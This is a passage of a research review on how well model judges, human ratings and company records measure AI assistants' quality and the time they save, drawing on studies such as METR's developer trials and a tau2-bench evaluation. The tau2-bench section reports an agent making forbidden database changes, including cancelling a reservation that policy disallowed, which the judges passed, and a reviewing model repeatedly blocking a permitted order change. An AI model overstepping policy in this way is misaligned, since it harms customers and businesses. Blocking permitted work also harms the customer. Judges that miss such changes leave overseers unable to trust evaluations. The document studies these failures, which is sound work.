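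GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have since done clearly better. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from limited ability, and developers have reduced them without first improving human taste.

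Correctness is one of the main things judges still disagree about. When two of Cao and colleagues' judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. The judges also weighted these qualities differently. One version of Google's Gemma model gave empathy more weight than correctness. Fitting new weights to reference labels raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%, with gains for all 21 judges. New weights can't help much, though, if a judge is wrong about which answer is correct.

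Such errors are more likely in specialist fields. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that dietitians agreed with model judges on 68% of comparisons and clinical psychologists on 64%. These figures show that model judges differ from experts, but not whose advice would have worked better.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. Judges could not have learned this error from human raters' example, because people have no model family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which judges recognised and favoured their own writing, and later work that traced the preference to how familiar the text was. If familiarity is the cause, using a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because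 its training data may have been similar.

In a test of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, none of the five judges met the study's criterion for favouring models from its own family. This is mildly reassuring, but failing to detect a bias doesn't show that none exists. The test covered only two small student models, and no dental expert had graded the responses.

Model judges also make the same mistakes as one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, on 5,003 human-labelled pairs of a text and a criterion. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, where independent errors would have given 50.3%. The researchers had expected such different designs to make different mistakes.

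On criteria with graded levels, the judges consistently agreed with each other more than with people. For a set of essays by language learners, agreement among judges was 0.38 and agreement with the human labels was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Error" means a departure from the human label, so the judges may have been right in some of these cases. Shared strictness could also explain part of the agreement among judges, since Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did on most of these datasets.

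Developers often use several judges and trust the verdicts they agree on. This works well only if the judges fail on different items. Suppose three judges each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time.

Now suppose that 20% of the questions contain a trap that fools all three judges, such as a wrong answer written very confidently, and that on the rest each judge errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each judge is still right on 70% of questions, but a unanimous verdict is now right only 73% of the time. Adding more judges that fall for the same traps can't raise the accuracy of a majority vote above 80%.

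Better models may have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. In their own data, sending the cases Jev was unsure of to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

### When the transcript looks fine

An AI agent can hold a polite, orderly conversation while doing the wrong thing to a customer's account. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured how often judges miss such errors on tau2-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer. The agent can change a database and must follow a written policy. Im ran each of 90 tasks three times with every combination of two agent models and four configurations of safety checks, for 2,160 episodes.

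The benchmark's scoring compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and a log of the agent's actions, but it had neither the key nor the policy. When Im ran it twice on the same episode, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

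In one of these episodes, a customer asked to cancel a flight reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended pleasantly, and the judge passed the episode.

Im also tried a simple rule that uses no model. It fails an episode if the agent changed the database when the task didn't call for it, or didn't change it when the task did. To compare the evaluators, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any of the scores. When the results are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, the judge matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly 58% of the time, the rule 77% and the benchmark 82%.

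The two annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The original judge passed all 11. It had seen only shortened versions of long records, so Im repeated the test with complete transcripts, stronger judges and, in half the runs, the policy document.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
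| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

The rule uses a small part of the answer key that the judges don't have, which is whether each task calls for a change. A business could write this down in advance, but only for the types of request it has foreseen. The rule also doesn't check whether the agent made the right change, so it missed 25 episodes in which a change was due and the agent made one with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

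I don't think the table supports missing evidence as the explanation for the judges' failures on the forbidden changes. The judges read a conversation rather than the database the benchmark checks, but the log showed the agent making those changes, and the human annotators identified them without the answer key.

GPT-4.1 mini still passed all 11 when it had the policy and the full transcript, so these were mostly the model's own errors. The policy mainly made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter. It caught every forbidden change, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right.

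One of the safety checks in the same experiment shows the effect of missing evidence more clearly. A second model reviewed each database change before the agent made it, using a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, a customer wanted to modify a pending order, which the policy allowed. The order's status appeared at character 950, so even a better model could not have found it in the digest. The reviewing model rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed the status, and the episode ended without the change being made.

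Im's results have limits. The customers were simulated, all the judges came from OpenAI, and 11 forbidden changes is a small sample. The annotators disagreed on policy compliance in about a quarter of episodes even after meeting to align their criteria, and no evaluator did better than always answering "compliant". A correct database also doesn't show that a customer was better off. But Im cites a separate study of 9,876 runs on the same benchmark in which judges were also poor at identifying failures.

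### Telling the errors apart

Researchers need human ratings, judge scores and outcomes for the same items to separate the three sources of error. If they have only ratings and judge scores, they can't tell whether a judge has corrected a human mistake or made a new one, because in both cases its scores differ from the ratings. If they have only judge scores and outcomes, they can see that the judge was wrong but not whether people would have been wrong too.

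Take a possible bias towards long answers. Let $H$ be the human rating, $J$ the judge's score, $Y$ the outcome and $L$ the length, all on standardised scales, and fit

$$H = b_H Y + c_H L + e_H, \qquad J = b_J Y + c_J L + e_J.$$

The coefficient $c_H$ is the extra credit that people give a longer answer when the outcome is the same, and $c_J$ is the same quantity for the judge. If both are well above zero, the judge probably inherited the bias. If only $c_J$ is well above zero, the bias is the judge's own. This assumes that $Y$ measures everything that matters, but a long answer might also teach the user something that $Y$ doesn't measure. To prove that the judge inherited the bias, researchers would have to remove it from the training ratings and check that it disappears from the judge.

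The researchers need one more comparison to tell whether missing evidence caused the errors. They give a group of people exactly what the judge read, then give both the people and the judge the test results or records as well. If both fail at first and improve with the extra material, the missing evidence caused the errors.

Datasets with human labels, judge scores and outcomes are very rare. Rao and Callison-Burch have human labels and judge scores. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) covers three judges' verdicts on 8,743 combinations of agent and task from SWE-bench, a software benchmark that runs tests to check the work. Sharma and colleagues' 266 misconceptions come close to having all three, if the truth of an answer counts as an outcome. Im has all three for 120 of the 2,160 episodes, but the human labels come from careful annotators rather than ordinary users. None of these datasets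 records whether anyone saved time, learned more or recovered sooner.

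## Do programmers' ratings of AI help match their measured productivity?

Programmers' ratings of AI help seem to match their measured productivity poorly, though the evidence is limited. Unlike the datasets in the previous section, a few studies of programming recorded both what people thought of their AI assistant and how long the work took. In the best known of these studies, experienced developers believed that AI had cut their working time by a fifth, but it had made the work take longer.

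That result is about whether AI helps at all. A company training a judge usually needs to know whether people can tell which of two assistants is better. There is less evidence on that, and most of it comes from one older experiment.

### Seven models and a clock

In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 people, mostly computer science students, solve short programming problems in an online code editor. Each person had either no AI or one of seven models, all long obsolete. Three suggested code whenever the programmer paused (autocomplete), and four answered questions in a chat window.

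Participants had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as they could, and a task counted as finished when the code passed hidden tests. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, because in ordinary work an assistant has no access to what the programmer has in mind. The editor logged how long each task took and how often participants accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat. At the end, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness out of 10.

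(Hidden tests are a limited standard. METR's *Notes*, a series of updates from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would turn down roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents had written for a software benchmark.)

People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The times below combine the autocomplete and chat versions of each model.

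| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks people finished. The seventh model, GPT-4o, was available only through chat. It saved 60 seconds and got the highest rating, 6.9, but it was added later, so people weren't randomly assigned to it.

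Programmers worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but not in proportion to the scores. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

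The three models ranked in the same order on helpfulness ratings, how often participants accepted their suggestions, and how often participants copied their output. CodeLlama-34b came last on all three measures, below a model that saved no time. Participants also rated chat as considerably more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about as well with either.

Participants had reasons for disliking CodeLlama-34b. Of those who commented on its autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. CodeLlama-34b also made some suggestions in the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other models'. Participants noticed the delay, but it didn't measurably slow them down.

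Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but that is a strong claim to base on so few models. GPT-3.5 came first in every column of the table, including time. The columns differ only in how they rank the two CodeLlama models, and the differences between those two in acceptance and copying could be chance. Each participant also used only one assistant, so they had no other model to compare it with. Ratings might match performance better if people saw two answers side by side, as they usually do when a company collects data for a reward model.

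One measure of behaviour, how often programmers kept the code they had accepted, did match how quickly they finished tasks. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it with proper formatting, then delete it, so the researchers checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was kept more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. Whether programmers keep a suggestion may therefore predict their productivity better than whether they accept it, though this comparison also covers only three models.

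### Developers who felt faster

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

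The trial measured the proportional change in time,

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1,$$

so a negative figure means that AI saved time. In the table, the ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, and the last two rows come from a follow-up experiment.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
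| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The developers had a good idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated 0.64 with the actual times on tasks where they could use AI and 0.59 on the others. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which neither a developer nor a model reading the transcript can observe on a single task.

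The developers also reported how long they spent on each task, and usually recorded their screens as a check. Those times showed a slowdown, even though the developers' overall impression was of a speed-up.

Recordings of 74 of the tasks suggest that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If people judge speed partly by effort, this would help explain why they felt faster, but the trial didn't test that.

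The evidence for a gap between belief and measurement is stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. METR (2026) reports an interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, which barely excludes no effect. Even if the true figure were 2%, the developers' belief would be wrong by 22 percentage points. If we treat this as a 95% interval and work on a logarithmic scale, the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error) from zero and about 5 from the developers' belief.

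The slowdown also depends more on the setting than the perception gap does. Becker and colleagues found evidence that it was partly due to the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them, and they expected better models to change the result. A small new project might have shown a large gain even in 2025. The evidence for the perception gap still comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools. In 2026 METR knew of no other study that had collected beliefs and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

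### The tasks missing from the follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust this experiment to measure the effect of AI. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The 10 returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

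METR's estimate for the original developers went from 19% more time to 18% less. METR calls the new result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, seems to make this mistake, since it describes the estimate as essentially unchanged.

METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. An increasing share of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

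Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI shortens six of them by 5% and four by 60%. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps the four tasks that AI shortens by 60% out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%.

An outside re-analysis fits this explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers may have some sense of where AI helps more, even if they overestimate how much it helps overall.

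Other problems make the size of the effect uncertain. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran an AI agent on one task while working on another found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR believes developers were probably faster by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much faster.

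### Asking people, and a way around the missing tasks

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, since AI can speed up work that wasn't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't need. The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

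Working three times as fast would cut the time a task takes by 67%. That is far outside both intervals in the follow-up experiment, although the people and tasks were different, and the experiment had lost many of the tasks that suited AI best. The survey also has selection problems, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. It had no measured outcomes to check their answers against.

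METR closely examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier perception gap and adjusted for it. But they may have adjusted too much, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

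METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) is a pilot that compared two AI models, so no one had to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

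Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back tasks suited to AI. The design doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and one task is a narrow basis for ranking two models. But developers use judges to choose between assistants, so comparing two models is more relevant than comparing AI with no AI. If researchers also collected ratings in such a trial, they could check whether users prefer the model that helps them get more done.

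### Equal quality at seventy times the cost

Time isn't the only thing a rating can miss. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, compared the quality of what people produced with an AI system against the amount of conversation it took. They measured cost in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and counted the AI's tokens at half weight because reading is faster than writing:

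$$C = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{AI tokens}.$$

Among travel-planning sessions in the top quality band, length varied about 70-fold, from 854 to 60,324. That task involved no programming, but length also varied widely in data analysis and chart-making. Longer sessions tended to give better results when people were writing up related research (a correlation of +0.55) and worse results when they were making charts (−0.48).

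If users' ratings reflected how much work a session took, then among sessions of equal quality, those that took more work should get lower ratings. Imai and colleagues tested six subjective measures and found this clearly only for satisfaction, which had a correlation of −0.24 with the amount of work once they controlled for quality. Four others, including ratings of speed and of outcome quality, showed no clear relationship. Confidence in the result had a correlation of +0.41, so people who had put more work into a chart tended to be more confident in it, though this figure comes from only 42 sessions.

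In this study, a model judge scored quality using a rubric. Its scores correlated 0.68 with human scores on one dataset and 0.74 on the other, while the two human scorers' scores correlated 0.81 with each other. Both human scorers were researchers on the study and used the same rubric as the judge, so these correlations show little more than agreement. The judge's scores were almost unrelated to what users thought of their own sessions, with correlations between −0.09 and +0.14.

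This weakens the result on confidence most. The longer sessions may have produced better charts in ways the judge missed, in which case the users were right to be more confident. The spread in token use is better supported, because Imai and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped sessions by users' own ratings of the outcome, and counting tokens doesn't require a judge.

### More code, and somewhat more software

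Researchers could ignore opinions altogether and use the records that software companies already keep, but these don't agree with one another either. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a firm whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it.)

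The study covered 802 developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

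The typical pull request got larger, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which human reviewers left written comments fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

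The company undid merged changes no more often than before, which is mildly reassuring. He et al. point out that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient or automatic. They also acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the additional code accomplished.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect on software releases as well as coding activity. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers using all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (small saved changes to a program) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

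The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the code and get it ready for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that code $A$ and human effort $H$ count equally at one stage of the work. With that elasticity, the output of the stage is

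$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If code and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling the code raises output by 21%. No amount of code can raise output more than 26% above its starting level.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces and measured each app's use by its number of downloads or user ratings. The number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

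### What a judge would have learned from these developers

A judge trained on the ratings in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment would have learned, correctly, to prefer GPT-3.5 to either CodeLlama model. It would also have learned to prefer CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b, although people worked faster with CodeLlama-34b. Programmers had some good reasons for their ratings, such as marking down a suggestion in the wrong programming language. But a judge that reads only the text can't detect that a reply took 10 seconds to arrive, and may learn to associate the lower ratings with the wording of the answers instead.

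After METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the work had taken 19% longer. A judge trained on their beliefs would have predicted the same 20% saving. Removing rater noise wouldn't have helped, because the average belief was wrong. If developers overestimate every assistant by the same amount, the error cancels out when the judge compares two of them, and it can still pick the better one. But if they overestimate the more pleasant assistant by more, the judge will favour pleasantness over speed. The trial can't show which is true, because it compared AI with no AI rather than one assistant with another.

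A judge trained on satisfaction ratings from Imai and colleagues' users would have learned to mark down laborious sessions, while one trained on their confidence ratings would have learned to reward them. Company records wouldn't necessarily have been safer to train on. A judge trained to predict which pull requests were merged at the firm in He and colleagues' study would have learned what got through the firm's review process, and by April 2026 AI reviewers were checking more of its pull requests than people were.

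## Can a model estimate how long work takes and how much time AI saves?

A model can put software tasks in order of length almost as well as the developers who do them, though it is less reliable about how many hours each one takes. The evidence that it can estimate how much time AI saved is much weaker. To test an estimate of length, researchers only need to time the task. A saving is a comparison,

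$$\text{savings factor} = \frac{\text{time without AI}}{\text{time with AI}},$$

and a person normally does a task only once, so one of the two times is always missing. (A factor of 5 means that AI cut the time by 80%.)

Someone can be good at estimating how long work takes and bad at estimating how much time AI saves. The developers in METR's 2025 trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI made the work faster or slower.

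### A thousand tickets with recorded times

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) used Anthropic's model Claude to analyze 100,000 of its own conversations with users. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed without AI and how many minutes the user had spent with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Both times were guesses, and the conversations didn't show any checking or rewriting that users did after they left the chat.

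The researchers first tested whether the estimates were stable. When they reworded the question, the new estimates of time without AI correlated 0.89 to 0.93 with the old ones. But a judge that made the same mistake every time would also pass this test, so they compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 tickets (descriptions of a bug to fix or a feature to add) from open-source software projects. Each ticket came with the developers' initial estimate and the time they logged.

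| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on log values |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten finished tickets | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Rank correlation measures only whether the estimates put the tickets in the right order. Correlation on log values also depends on how far apart the times are, and treats a doubling from one hour to two the same as a doubling from ten to twenty. Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude as only slightly worse than the developers, which is fair for the order, but the difference on log values is large. Squaring those correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation and Claude's for about 21%.

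Claude had much less information than the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. It saw only each ticket's title and description, and a ticket like "export fails for some users" could need a one-line fix or a week of work. Missing information therefore probably explains some of the gap, but the test doesn't measure how much, because it never gave Claude the code. The developers may also have had an unfair advantage, since someone who promises to finish a job in four hours may stop at four hours, or log four hours however long it took.

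Giving Claude ten finished tickets made little difference. The log correlation rose by only 0.02, which could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000, and Claude's ordering of the tickets got slightly worse. The examples may have given Claude a better idea of the usual range of times, but it couldn't learn from them what work the next ticket involved.

### Good correlations, wrong savings

Claude's estimates were also too long for short tasks and too short for long ones, and overall they were more often too long than too short. Correlations don't measure how much these errors distort an estimate of time saved.

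Suppose a judge's estimate, in hours, is always $2\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the true time without AI. It estimates 1 hour for a 15-minute task, 4 hours for a 4-hour task and 8 hours for a 16-hour task. Both of its correlations with the truth are 1. If a user finishes the 15-minute task in 10 minutes with AI, the real saving is 33%, but the saving based on the judge's estimate is 83%. If another user finishes the 16-hour task in 4 hours with AI, the real saving is 75%, but the estimated saving is 50%.

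Averaging over more conversations doesn't remove this error, because it depends on the length of the task. If people mostly bring short tasks to the AI, the estimated average saving will be too high. The error also distorts comparisons between groups, because the 16-hour task is 64 times as long as the 15-minute one, but the judge estimates that it is only 8 times as long. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that the real differences between tasks are probably larger than they report, and the real times somewhat shorter.

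The ticket test therefore offers little support for the 80% figure. Tamkin and McCrory note that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss of time. They suggest that the trials used older models, or that the chats left out the work users did afterwards.

Somewhat newer models made similar errors. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need for various tasks, with examples of typical times in the prompt. On a set of cybersecurity puzzles with recorded solving times, both models ranked the puzzles roughly correctly by solving time but consistently overestimated how long they took. The recorded time is for the first solver, who is presumably faster than a typical expert, so this comparison may exaggerate the error. On software bugs that annotators had sorted into four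 bands of expected length, the estimates were again compressed into too narrow a range.

Liu and colleagues got better results without asking a model for its opinion at all. They worked out each task's difficulty $b$ from which AI models had solved it, then used tasks with known human times to fit

$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}.$$

Tasks took people about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty. For the cybersecurity puzzles, 92.3% of the resulting predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time, though the researchers had to leave out puzzles that no model had solved. This method predicts how long people take without help, so it doesn't estimate how much time AI saves.

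### Seven people's coding sessions

The time a task takes with AI is easier to measure, because software keeps logs. Logs are more reliable than the model's own estimates, at least for the models tested in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026). GPT-5 took 41 to 75 seconds on each of six small tasks, and its advance estimates were 6 to 26 times too long.

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR published an attempt to calculate how much time AI saves, using logs and a model judge. The data were 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The calculation had four steps.

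1. Divide each person's day into 10-minute windows and count those in which the person typed at least one message. This is the time with AI. A window counts once even if the person was running several agents.
2. Have GPT-4o shorten each transcript by summarising what the agent did, while keeping the changes to the code.
3. Have GPT-5 read the shortened transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the work by hand.
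4. Add up the estimates for the day and divide by the time from the first step.

The first step can overestimate or underestimate the time spent. A message that took ten seconds to write counts as ten minutes, and half an hour of testing the result without sending a message may not be counted at all.

The judge was supposed to exclude work that existed only because of the agent. It was told to count zero minutes for setting up agents and for anything the user rejected or abandoned, and to ignore trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed. But it had to infer success from the user's reactions, so a task counted as a success if the user said thanks or moved on without complaint. Deng found that the judge also tended to count tasks as successes when the user simply quit. The judge read each session separately, so it couldn't detect when a later session undid or repeated the work.

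The seven people's savings factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 allowing for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average and used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day. The person with the lowest used it for a little over an hour. One of the most extreme sessions had a factor of 196. The user had typed two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and the judge estimated that the work would take 785 minutes by hand.

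Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the finished work. On a log scale, the judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. They were usually within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, and mostly higher.

Deng lists the 0.83 alongside the lower correlations of 0.67 and 0.46 from the ticket test, but they measure different things. The ticket test compared estimates with recorded times, while the 0.83 compares the judge's estimates with human estimates. Nobody did the 34 tasks without AI, so there are no recorded times to check either set of estimates against. If the human estimates correlated 0.67 with the true times, as the developers' estimates did in the ticket test, the judge's correlation with the true times could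 mathematically be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.97.

At the end of a few working days, several staff members also estimated how many times faster Claude Code had made them. All their estimates were lower than the judge's. If they overestimated AI's help, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the judge was even further off.

Deng treats the factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain, and lists a comparison with a randomised trial as future work. METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to work without AI, so such a trial would be hard to run. A trial that compares two AI models, like METR's pilot with a fixed research task, could still partly test the judge's estimates. If people using the two models did equally good work, a sound judge should estimate that both pieces would take roughly the same time by hand, even if one took twice as long to make with AI.

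### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI, a research group, adapted Deng's method and applied it to 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read a pull request's description and a sample of the changed code, then estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI used the middle of the three estimates, spread the hours over the days when the author had saved changes, and added them up for 41 core contributors.

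This design doesn't need a measurement of the time with AI. If a contributor's output for one day would take more than 24 hours by hand, then the contributor had help, did some of the work earlier, or got too high an estimate from the judges. The share of such days was 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 and 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. (It was 2.0% in the quarter when the project began, but that quarter contains only 101 working days across all contributors, so the figure rests on about two of them.)

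The three models agreed almost perfectly on the relative size of pull requests, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on log values, but much less on the hours. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model might estimate 25 hours for a day's work that another estimates at 10. The share of days above 24 hours therefore depends heavily on which model is right.

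The rise over time is more believable than the level, because a judge that always overestimates would do so in both years. That reasoning fails if the code changed in a way that skews the estimates. For example, if newer agents write longer code for the same job, the judges' estimates may rise even though the amount of work hasn't.

On 20 pull requests, letting the models reason at length changed Epoch AI's median estimate by about 10%, and then giving them the full code and tools for reading files typically changed nothing further. The estimates are therefore stable, but Epoch AI had no recorded times to compare them with. Epoch AI notes that Deng's check against human estimates doesn't carry over, because Epoch AI's judges read finished code rather than whole sessions. It presents its results as an upper bound on the time saved.

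### When the hours are right and the value is wrong

Even a judge that estimated every task's length perfectly could greatly overstate what AI had contributed. Suppose a programmer spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on the usual work at the usual speed. In the remaining hour, an AI agent builds a tool that colours the test logs, which would have taken 20 hours to build by hand. The judge correctly estimates that the day's output would have taken 27 hours without AI, a savings factor of 3.4.

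But the programmer would never have spent 20 hours on that tool. If it is worth about 1.5 hours of the usual work, the programmer produced 8.5 hours' worth of value that day instead of 8, a gain of 6%. METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work people do only because AI has made it quick.

Tasks that people would not have done without AI seem to be common. Deng cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude was of this kind. One METR staff member assessed eight finished pieces of work and counted three and a half of them as this kind. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand.

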